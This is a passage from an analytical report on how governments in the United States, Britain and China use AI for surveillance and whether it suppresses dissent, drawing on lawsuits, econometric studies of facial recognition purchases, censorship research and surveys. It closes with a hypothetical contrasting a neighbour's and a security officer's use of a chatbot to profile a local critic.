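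In September 2026 the campaign group Common Cause filed a broader suit accusing federal agencies of illegally surveilling and intimidating peaceful observers (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the MacArthur Justice Center have sued for documents about retaliation against people who film agents (Law360, *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*). If they win, the released files could help settle the other cases.

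Even if the plaintiffs are right about the databases, it would be hard to isolate the databases' effect on other observers. Federal officers shot and killed two observers, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Someone who stopped filming agents after that may have feared being shot more than being identified by facial recognition.

### Dossiers, phones and social media

Immigration agencies use several other tools to decide whom to look for and where. The public evidence on them is weaker, and much of it is second-hand. MeriTalk's description of the number-plate tool is based on the DHS inventory. The table's information on phone location data and the products of the data companies Palantir and Babel Street comes from *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), an ACLU of Massachusetts article that draws on 404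 Media and others.

| Tool | Input | Output | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's number-plate AI | Scans of number plates | Vehicle movements and patterns that may interest investigators | Drivers |
| ELITE, made by Palantir for ICE | Personal data combined from many sources | A map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each, and a confidence score for the person's address | Immigrants whom ICE may deport |
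| Babel Street's software | Public and non-public data about people | Patterns and "suspicious activity" | Potentially anyone in the data, including visa holders |
| Phone location data | Precise locations of phones | Where people have been, including at protests | Anyone carrying a phone |

ELITE's confidence score rates how likely a person is to live at an address, not how dangerous they are or what they believe. This makes ELITE a tool for finding people whom ICE already wants to deport. It would become a tool of repression if officials put people on the map because of their politics, and there is no way to tell from the app's description whether they do.

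Epstein claims that Palantir and Babel Street use machine learning to flag criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious. This would be clear political surveillance, but Epstein's article doesn't identify anyone the software flagged for that reason. Epstein also says that location data makes it easy to follow people at protests, which is a claim about what the data allows rather than about a particular search.

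Not every Palantir product in the inventory analyses people. FedScoop describes one that uses generative AI for ordinary office work, helping programmers fix code and query databases.

Police can also search a national network of number-plate readers run by the company Flock Safety. Its cameras photograph passing vehicles, and an officer who searches for a plate sees where and when cameras recorded it, including those of other police forces. The officer enters a reason for the search, which the system logs.

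These logs provide the best evidence of searches connected with protests. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an analysis of more than 12 million Flock searches from roughly the previous ten months. The EFF found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Officers had typed the reasons for their searches themselves, so there is little doubt that these searches were related to protests.

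Hundreds of searches are a tiny share of 12 million. The true number is probably higher, because an officer can type a vague reason such as "investigation". Some of the searches may have been legitimate, for instance if police were looking for a driver who had hit a marcher. The logs don't record what officers did with the results.

Local cameras can also serve federal agencies, which often benefit when local police expand their surveillance, according to Epstein. People across the political spectrum oppose Flock, according to the reporter Sam Biddle in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

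### How officials chose student protesters

The strongest evidence that the US government has punished dissent concerns foreign students and academics who joined pro-Palestinian protests. In 2025 the government revoked visas and tried to deport several of them. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses.

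Judge Young (2025) explains in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* how officials gathered the names. In early March 2025, DHS leaders told Peter Hatch, who runs an intelligence office at ICE's investigative branch, to review the more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission. This private website profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Most of the names the office investigated came from there. Others came from the website of Betar US, a pro-Israel group, and from senior officials.

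Hatch testified that a small number of analysts would have needed six months to review so many names, so the agency formed a "Tiger Team" with analysts from units that normally worked on terrorism, espionage, cybercrime and trade. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the people it reviewed. Hatch put the total number of reports about the student protests at roughly 100 to 200. He had held his post since 2019, and nobody had asked him to review protest activity before 2025.

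The reports went to another ICE division, which could refer a person to the State Department. A senior official there decided on visas. For permanent residents, he made a recommendation to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who had to decide personally.

The file analysts compiled on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped to lead protests at Columbia University, contained news articles, social media posts and an article from Canary Mission. It recorded no criminal history. The referral letter mentioned a protest where somebody had handed out leaflets written by Hamas, but nobody had alleged that Khalil handed out any.

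Government lawyers called the idea of a policy against pro-Palestinian views "silly" and a product of the plaintiffs' imagination, according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. Young disagreed, finding "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had set out to chill the free speech of non-citizens.

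The claim that AI selected the students comes from the press. On 6 March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find students who appeared to support Hamas, and would then revoke their visas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". ICE investigators issued their report on Khalil the same day.

The State Department used the name "Catch and Revoke" as the title of a cable it sent on 28 February. The cable told consular officers to use the government's law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, including those in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone who misused it. A later cable reported that revocations from 1 March to 15 April 2025 were 150 per cent higher than in the same weeks of 2024. The law enforcement systems could include AI, but an ordinary database that sends an alert after an arrest would also fit the description.

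The press report and the testimony may both be true, since the State Department could have scanned social media with AI while ICE worked through Canary Mission's list. But the testimony describes a process that needed no AI. Canary Mission, a private group, had already done much of the searching, and the government supplied the analysts and the power to deport. Canary Mission may have used software to find people, but that would not make its list a government AI system.

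The Tiger Team's main limit was the time people took to research and write up thousands of names. AI could make a difference here, because LLMs speed up this kind of work.

In January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered a remedy to help members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part. Both sides have filed their arguments in the appeal, and the court has not yet set a hearing date, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

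### The lawsuit over social media monitoring

Another lawsuit is directly about whether the government uses AI to look for disfavoured opinions. Three labour unions, representing car workers, communications workers and teachers, sued DHS and the State Department in October 2025. EFF is one of the organisations representing the unions. Their current complaint, EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), alleges that a "vast surveillance apparatus" uses AI to monitor what non-citizens lawfully in the country write online.

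The government's reply mainly disputed whether the court could hear the case. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argued that the unions offered only surveys and anonymous members as evidence of harm, and that immigration decisions belong in immigration courts. It also disputed the unions' reading of a March 2025 cable on social media checks. The cable allows officers to revoke a visa only on specific information that the holder is ineligible under the law, not on mere suspicion.

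The limits in the cable are a safeguard, but a weaker one if officials interpret support for terrorism broadly. At the *AAUP* trial, Hatch said that his analysts looked for signs ranging from statements supporting a terrorist leader to giving money to a terrorist group, and that he had received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations".

The government's memorandum also gives one of the few official figures on the scale of the checks. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that handles work permits, asylum and naturalisation, completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would consider antisemitic activity on social media as grounds for refusing applications, and in August it extended the checks to all applicants for benefits it grants at its discretion.

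The total comes to about 50 checks per working day, which staff could do by hand, so it is not evidence that the agency used AI. But it doesn't disprove the unions' claim that the government monitors millions of people, because software could scan many accounts and pass only a few to an official for an individual check.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. EFF (2026) called this a victory. The decision settles only that the unions may sue and that the court may hear them. Courts treat plausible allegations as true when considering a motion to dismiss, so Hellerstein did not rule on whether the AI programme exists.

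The judge ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and scheduled a conference for 21 October, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The unions can now seek internal documents and testimony, which could reveal what software the agencies use. The government may resist by claiming privilege, as it did over White House communications in the *AAUP* case.

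The unions also drew Hellerstein's attention to a July 2026 ruling in which a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy supposedly meant to fight censorship. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge held that a coalition of researchers was likely to prove the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation. The ruling supports the claim that officials have used visa rules against protected speech, but not the claim about AI.

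### Britain's intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies disclose much less than immigration agencies, even in democracies. On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study focused on Britain. It had to rely on leaked documents, vague procurement requests and public statements.

American and British intelligence agencies have publicly acknowledged using AI. In 2021 GCHQ, Britain's electronic eavesdropping agency, said it had fully embraced AI to find patterns in vast amounts of global data, according to Reuters' *Britain's GCHQ cyber spies embrace the AI revolution* (2021). Privacy International quotes a 2024 joint statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services. They said their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large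 collections of data.

The study also documents investment, although some of it is only loosely linked to AI. The British government promised its national security investment fund an extra £330 million over four years from 2025, for technologies that "may" include AI. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a contract to host data for the intelligence agencies. AI could analyse that data, but the contract does not show that it does.

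Privacy International is more cautious about what the agencies do with AI. It concludes that they "appear" to use it to collect and make sense of huge amounts of public and private data. It thinks it "likely" that their systems can analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. These inferences are plausible because commercial products offer similar functions, but they concern the systems' capabilities and don't show whom the agencies have searched for.

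The study also warns that AI may change surveillance as much as the growth of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, and that agencies in most other countries probably use it with few restrictions too. The first claim is a prediction, and Privacy International says it only "suspects" the second. The evidence from Britain shows interest in AI, spending on it and some use of it, but doesn't connect a British intelligence system to a particular protester, journalist or critic.

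In May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described a different use of AI. Arab News' *UK cyberspying chief calls AI ‘an unstoppable force’ and warns about Russia* reports that the agency is planning a national shield based on AI agents to defend against cyberattacks. Using AI to protect power stations from hackers would not count as using it against a population.

### The governments' defence and the critics' reply

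DHS says agents in the field often have little information and have to search several separate systems to confirm who someone is, and that Mobile Fortify makes this faster. It also lists protecting victims among the app's purposes. GCHQ gives catching child abusers and countering hostile disinformation as reasons for using AI. These are legitimate aims, and it would be hard to search the large amounts of data involved without software.

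Governments also point to their legal powers. Congress has given the secretary of state wide authority over visas, and both executive orders behind the visa policy require officials to follow the law. Critics reply that the law often doesn't cover the technology. Reason notes that no comprehensive federal law regulates the US government's use of facial recognition. The magazine quotes Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, as saying that Congress never authorised DHS to scan faces on the street and that the technology is unreliable.

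Buying data from companies may also weaken legal protections. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police need a warrant to track someone through phone location records for an extended period. In the Intercept discussion, Jason Koebler of 404 Media argued that contractors do things for the government that it would need a warrant to do itself.

In Britain, Privacy International complains that new rules on AI repeatedly exempt the intelligence agencies. Brian Leveson, the commissioner who oversees investigatory powers, has warned that AI could widen surveillance and make it harder to keep that surveillance proportionate. However, in a study summarised in Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, a majority supported the agencies' use of personal data for their operations, though people were wary of sharing it with political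 parties or companies.

The last defence of these systems is that people review their results. Mobile Fortify returns only "possible matches", and in the visa cases analysts, managers and a senior State Department official all examined the files. John Armstrong, who made the visa decisions, testified that mistakes could lead to another attack like the Boston Marathon bombing or 9/11.

Human review can catch a wrong match if the reviewer has the time and training, but DHS was still developing the training for Mobile Fortify in January 2026. Review offers less protection when the policy itself is unlawful. The officials who handled Khalil's case identified him correctly and sent his file to more senior officials because of his part in the protests, as the policy required.

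Policies can also change while the databases remain. In 2021 Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas instructed ICE that a non-citizen's use of free speech rights should never be a factor in enforcement. Less than four years later, another administration had ICE analysts researching protesters.

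## Statistical studies, surveys and interviews on whether it suppresses dissent

The American lawsuits may reveal whether officials kept files on people who watched immigration agents, but not how many others stopped watching. To measure how surveillance affects a whole population, researchers have to compare places or people under different amounts of it, and such comparisons can easily mislead.

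Comparing the number of protests in different cities can't by itself show whether police cameras suppress dissent. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so cities with many cameras may have more protests than cities with few, even if the cameras prevent some. The comparison can also make surveillance technology look effective when it has no effect, because a rich city may buy more of it and also have fewer angry residents.

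### Police purchases after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect in the relationship between facial recognition and unrest in China. They took 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by any of 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 signed by police and other security bodies. One 2018 contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

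Both measures are rough. "Unrest" includes demands and threats, and protests make up only about a quarter of the events. The companies include camera makers such as Hikvision, and the buyers include "smart city" offices, so some contracts may have little to do with watching crowds. The article's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its averages imply nearly 20,000 events, about twice the stated total. They also imply that other public bodies signed more AI contracts than security bodies did, but the text gives 6,557 contracts for other public bodies and 28,023 for security bodies.

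The first step was to test whether police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Beraja and colleagues estimated this equation for each prefecture (an administrative area below the province, usually a city and its surroundings) and each quarter of a year:

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β·Unrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | Facial recognition purchases by the security bodies of prefecture *i* in the quarter after *t* |
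| Unrestᵢₜ | Unrest in the same prefecture in quarter *t* |
| β | The number to be estimated: how much purchases rise after unrest |
| αₜ | Anything that affected all of China in that quarter, such as a national campaign |
| γᵢ | Lasting features of the prefecture, such as its location |
| δₜXᵢ | Local income, population and government revenue, whose effects may change from quarter to quarter |
| εᵢₜ | Everything else |

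Because of αₜ and γᵢ, the equation compares each prefecture with itself at other times, after removing national trends, rather than comparing a restless city with a quiet one.

The estimate of β was about 0.2. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary, here about 18 events), purchases later rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and most in the quarter after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

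A local crisis could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. For example, on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one prefecture while a crowd gathers in another that is equally tense. If the second prefecture then buys more facial recognition, the crowd is a more likely reason than the storm. They combined 18 weather measurements with a marker for unrest elsewhere that day, and had an algorithm choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by those combinations.

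This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The size is uncertain because the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. All these estimates are in the same direction.

The method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A flood might also damage the local economy, but adjusting for income and government revenue hardly changed the result. Weather on its own did not predict purchases either, but this offers limited reassurance because weather on its own barely predicted unrest. The method relies on days when people were already protesting elsewhere.

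The police also appear to have used the AI they bought. After unrest, they bought more high-resolution cameras, which facial recognition needs. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

### Whether the purchases reduced later unrest

Simply checking whether unrest fell after a purchase would not work, because unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI:

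Unrestᵢₜ = β₁·AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂·Weatherᵢₜ + β₃·(Weatherᵢₜ × AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

AIstock is all the facial recognition the security bodies had bought up to the previous quarter. Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from weather conditions. β₁ measures the link between the stock and unrest in average weather, and β₂ measures how strongly favourable weather raises unrest. β₃ is the crucial coefficient, and it is negative if a larger stock weakens the effect of weather on unrest.

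In the basic version, β₂ was 0.92 and β₃ was −0.23. With an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, or about a quarter less. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from almost zero to about half.

The effect was larger where police had bought both AI and cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe it as a reduction of half, though their coefficients imply a reduction of more than 60 per cent. Cameras alone did not have this effect.

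The systems seem to have damped surges of unrest without reducing unrest overall. In average weather, the size of the AI stock made almost no difference (β₁ was −0.008). For AI and cameras combined, larger stocks went with more unrest in average weather, and with less only when the weather clearly favoured unrest.

Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random. A police force that buys AI may also recruit more informers or have more capable leaders, and these could damp the surges instead. Several checks make this less likely. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result does not simply reflect governments that like new technology. Adjusting for police hiring left the estimate almost unchanged. But no check can rule out the possibility that a hard-line police chief who buys facial recognition also locks up organisers.

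Relying on news coverage is another possible weakness. If police with better surveillance are also better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally have not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the study's counts closely match counts based on reports by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity.

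The study cannot show whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police had already detained them. Its data end in 2020, before the nationwide protests of 2022 and before police could use modern LLMs.

### Gains for suppliers and foreign buyers

Facial recognition companies also benefited from the unrest. Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first security contract in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Two years after the contract, these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers.

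Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared companies that won security contracts with companies whose first contract came from a non-security body in an equally restless place. In most versions of this comparison, the security contracts led to significantly more software. In one version, which adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference was too imprecise to be conclusive.

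Companies with such security contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only 1 per cent of them exported at all, and the estimate is apparently higher than that because it gives extra weight to companies with many subsidiaries. The researchers found 176 export deals in total, so the result depends on few cases.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police buy AI after unrest, the suppliers improve it, and the police become stronger. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

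The same four economists examined foreign buyers in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern for AI from the United States or for other advanced Chinese technologies. The imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the study does not show that they caused it, because a government that is already dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan.

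### Arrests and public spending

Fewer protests could mean that a government has satisfied people or that it has locked up the organisers. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to buy everyone's goodwill, for example with public services. In Xu's account, digital surveillance identifies the determined opponents, so the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

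Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that had adopted digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet adopted them. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods.

If Xu is right, people who have never criticised the government lose services because of surveillance. The comparison assumes the counties would have developed in the same way without the systems. That assumption fails if officials first installed the systems where they were already planning a crackdown. The study also covers digital surveillance in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI.

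Xu's findings are consistent with those of Beraja and colleagues, since arresting organisers would make later surges of protest smaller. But neither study tracked individuals to see whether cameras led to their arrest and whether those arrests prevented protests.

### The authoritarian data problem

Other researchers doubt that rulers can use AI to learn what people really think. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could make concentrating information, a weakness of 20th-century dictatorships, an advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, replies that AI does not remove the old conflict between rulers' desire to silence critics and their desire to know how many there are. People who are afraid to speak stop supplying that information.

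Heavy repression makes it hard for rulers to know how popular they are, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. This uncertainty does not necessarily favour the opposition. According to the formal model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), heavy repression also makes the ruler's popularity unclear to opponents, so they have to guess whether others would join them.

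In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained one version of AI language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives.

Training censorship software on censored text can make it less effective. People who fear punishment avoid certain subjects or use coded language, so the training posts contain few honest examples of dissent. When a crisis makes people speak openly, they use language that was not in the training data. Yang and Roberts (2023) add in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that free speech in democracies can help train AI used for repression.

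In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested the argument on ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity. Yang reports that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Farrell writes that adding more posts from Chinese platforms hardly helped, but that adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

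The test is valuable because it used a model from an operating company, which outsiders can rarely get. But it measures how well software sorts posts, not whether a government can stop a protest. Police who miss a post may still learn of a planned protest from an informer or a phone record.

### Foreign data, human reviewers and language models

If what people write freely abroad improves a censor's software, a government can collect it, but accounts differ on how much this helps. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that in simulations the foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data, partly because people in China write differently from people on Western platforms. This is compatible with Farrell's account, since a large improvement can still leave a gap. Neither Law nor Farrell says how large the gap is.

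Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that their posts do not teach the software the coded language used inside China.

Chinese companies still employ human censors, who also fill part of the gap. An example in Law's essay suggests that the combination can work fast. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms surged and then disappeared. One user reported that a joke about immortality, sent privately to a colleague on WeChat, never arrived. Although no training data could have covered this subject beforehand, blocking it only required someone to add a few terms to a list.

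Language models may weaken the data problem further. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples. The training data of a model trained on text from around the world already includes a great deal of uncensored Chinese. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on open-source LLMs and commercial AI systems, and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

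A government can also avoid some of the problem by censoring less, because permitting complaints gives its software more honest speech to learn from than banning all criticism does. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China lets the internet keep informing the central government while preventing people from using it to free themselves.

There is little evidence so far that AI has made repression cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. He considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the cost. Beraja and colleagues found lower police hiring, which suggests a saving in one area, but police forces may spend that money on cameras and software.

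Research on the political effects of LLMs is also thin. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review published in May 2026, Talgatova still calls on researchers to catch up with automated moderation and synthetic media. The statistical studies of purchases and arrests predate the wide use of LLMs, so their estimates don't measure what a police force gains from having one.

### Why predicting dissent produces false alarms

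A second argument for AI's weakness would hold even with perfect training data. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that systems for predicting dissent, like those for matching faces, have to trade false alarms against missed targets. They call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

The dilemma is severe because few people organise protests. Suppose that a government scores a million residents, 500 of whom will help to organise a protest next month. With a loose threshold, the software catches 90 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. With a strict threshold, it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

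| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Organisers missed | 50 | 200 |
| Other people flagged | 19,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | 2.2% | 23% |

With the loose threshold, about 98 of every 100 people on the list have no plans to protest. A salesman could still describe the software as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies almost all of the million residents correctly. Better software would shorten the list, but if there were only ten organisers, even a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would wrongly flag about 10,000 people.

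A state may not mind these errors, because the list can still help it decide whom to visit, even though it is useless as proof of guilt. Someone on the loose list has about a 1 in 45 chance of being an organiser, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a resident chosen at random. If the million residents had 1,000 local officers, each officer would have to make about 20 visits to see everyone on the list.

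The visits may serve the government's purpose even when the person is innocent. Someone who gets a warning for no apparent reason may conclude that the police know everything, and the neighbours may hear about it. In a democracy, a wrongly flagged person might sue or complain to a newspaper. Where neither is possible, the person bears most of the harm, as when a reported false match in Moscow led police to beat a 15-year-old boy. The mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that a state may be willing to lock up large numbers of people on weak evidence.

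Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false alarms eventually provoke a backlash. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, under which a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could be used to bar them from travelling or leaving home. People received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the restrictions, many of them holding blank sheets of paper, and in December the government abruptly lifted most of the rules.

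The protests show that digital control does not prevent all mass dissent. They are weaker evidence about predicting dissent, since the codes were supposed to measure infection risk and the Henan officials apparently changed them on purpose. The lockdowns also affected people whose codes were green, so people would probably have been angry even without software errors.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite Iran, where cameras did not stop women from defying the headscarf rules or prevent the protests of January 2026, which took place in all 31 provinces. They attribute the government's survival to extreme violence rather than technology. But researchers can observe only the protests that take place, so if a system stopped a hundred small gatherings and failed to stop one uprising, they would see the failure and miss the successes.

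Some of their other points apply however accurate the predictions are. People leave their phones at home once they learn that the police track them, so a model trained on last year's behaviour gets worse. Local officials may hide alarming figures from their superiors or inflate them to look vigilant. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for finding a known person or filtering predictable content. Court records and leaked files provide the best evidence for these uses, so a state that predicts poorly may still be dangerous to the critics it already knows.

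The article therefore does not contradict the estimates for Chinese prefectures. Facial recognition could make local unrest less likely to spread after police have identified some participants, yet be of little help against a crowd of people with no record of protest.

### Fear of being watched

Surveillance can also work without being accurate if people believe it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking at them. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) gives examples from China of surveillance technology whose powers were exaggerated. Police smart glasses with facial recognition worked only if a person stood still for several seconds. Billboards that shamed jaywalkers seemed to recognise them automatically, but people had gone through the photographs by hand.

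Interviews are the most direct way to learn whether such fears change behaviour. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey, Stevens and colleagues (2024) draw on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe to describe effects on privacy and on people's willingness to speak, meet and organise.

An earlier article by several of the same researchers, *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (2023), covers only Zimbabwe and is based on interviews with people who had been targets of state-sponsored surveillance. Interviewees described social media monitoring, other digital tools and human informers. Some effects reached people who were not targets. Colleagues stopped trusting one another, which made it harder for human rights defenders to organise. Some effects were different for women.

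These interviews are good evidence that surveillance can restrict political activity even when no one is arrested. They cannot show how common this is, because the researchers looked for people with experience of surveillance rather than drawing a random sample. People who gave up politics entirely are also hard to find and may not want to talk. Someone who suspects an informer, a tapped phone and a camera at the same time also cannot say how much of the fear is due to AI.

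*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Norwegian research institute PRIO, makes the stronger claim that facial recognition, movement tracking and predictive policing have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. This is plausible and fits what detained protesters in Moscow have described, but people who cannot hide may still be willing to act, as the case of the Delhi student shows.

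Experiments can isolate the effect of feeling watched, although those that do so best have taken place in democracies. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. Those who received the reminder were less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, though the effect depended on whether they considered such surveillance justified. The reminder probably caused the difference, because it was assigned at random. But the participants only said what they would do, and an unpopular comment carries less risk in the United States than in Iran.

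Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell sharply after the news and the trend remained lower. Unlike a survey, this method does not rely on people admitting that they are afraid. However, it measures reading rather than protest, and other changes in the news could have affected interest in the subjects. The study also concerns government monitoring in general, not AI.

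### Surveys in China

Surveys in China seem to show that most people welcome surveillance. *Between Security and Convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed more than 6,000 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States about facial recognition, and found that acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reports an earlier online survey in which 80 per cent of 2,209 respondents approved of social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct and often use little AI.

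One possible reason is that people know little about how the state uses such systems against critics. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), an experiment with 750 students in three regions. Telling students that the systems could be used for repression significantly reduced their support, while telling them that the systems help maintain social order did not increase it. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who had learned about the systems from state media.

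The experiment suggests that approval partly reflects what the government lets people know. It also shows that some students were willing to give a critical answer, at least on this subject. But students are not typical of the population, and some may have kept quiet because the new information frightened them.

Fear of answering honestly affects all such surveys. People who think the state reads everything have good reason to tell an interviewer that surveillance is fine, so reported approval could be highest where intimidation is most successful. Online surveys also leave out people without internet access and those who refuse to take part.

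Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) compared direct questions with list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. Even that may be too high, because some respondents will not have trusted the method. The same experiments suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the government.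 The question was about repression in general, so this figure includes people who fear police officers, employers or informers as well as cameras and software.

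## How state use differs from ordinary access to the same models

A state's use of a language model differs from ordinary use mainly in the data the state can give the model and in its power to act on the result. A police officer and a student can ask a model the same question about someone and get much the same answer, but only the officer can look up that person's phone records, address and travel history, and then arrest them.

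### One critic, two readers

Suppose a woman has written 400 public posts about corruption in her town. A hostile neighbour pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The model lists her complaints, the officials she names and the people who reply most often, and it guesses from her photographs which district she lives in.

If a neighbour and a security officer give a model the same woman's posts, they get the same summary. But the officer can also look up the phone number linked to her account and see whom she called on the evening of each post. If she called the same town hall clerk every time, the officer can summon both women the next morning. The neighbour could not have identified the clerk with any model, because call records are not public.

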